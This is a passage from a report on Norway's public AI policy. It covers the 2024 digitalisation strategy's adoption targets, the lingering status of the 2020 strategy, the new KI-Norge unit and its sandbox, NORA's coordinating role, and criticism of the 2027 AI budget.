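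### Coordination and the status of the 2020 strategy

The government published its broader digitalisation strategy in 2024. The AI part, *We will increase our efforts in prioritised areas*, sets targets with dates, which the 2020 strategy mostly lacked. The government wanted 80 per cent of its agencies to have adopted AI in 2025 and all of them by 2030. It also wants a national AI infrastructure by 2030, which it describes as computing power plus language models adapted to Norwegian and Sami. The adoption target is easy to measure but not very demanding, because an agency can adopt AI without using it for much.

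It is less clear what became of the 2020 strategy. The 2024 document covers most of the same subjects, but it states that the seven ethical principles from 2020 "still apply", and the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency bases its guidance on them. In September 2024 the government was still reporting on each of the old measures in a status list published by Stortinget. So the 2024 strategy replaced the 2020 one in practice, but not entirely. No decision formally replacing the 2020 strategy had been confirmed by December 2026, though a later document may have replaced it.

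In March 2025 the government announced KI-Norge, or AI Norway, a new unit inside the Digitalisation Agency. According to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), its two main jobs are to advise on AI and connect public agencies, companies and researchers, and to run a "sandbox" where Norwegian businesses can develop and test AI systems in a safe setting. Another agency, the Norwegian Communications Authority, is responsible for supervision under the EU's AI Act.

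NORA also connects people, at least in research. Pettersen wrote in 2022 that building a national AI ecosystem was mostly about building a community, and in 2025 the government gave part of that job to a new state body, KI-Norge. KI-Norge has not displaced NORA. NORA joined an official delegation to Canada in March 2026, and that June Aasland called it "an important coordinating body". But NORA's partners still pay a yearly fee to keep it running, while KI-Norge gets money from the state budget.

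Ruud (2026) reports in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* that the government proposed NOK 45.1 million for KI-Norge in 2027. In autumn 2026, Digi.no's *Her er lekkasjene* (2026) put the budget's AI measures at just over NOK 120 million, including work on security and a public chatbot for health services. The organisation Tek Norge thought this was far too little for the government's ambitions, Jørgenrud (2026) reports in *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet*. Ruud, who has worked in IT for about 30 years, objected that he could find out what KI-Norge would spend its money on, but found it harder to see what would be better in Norway afterwards.
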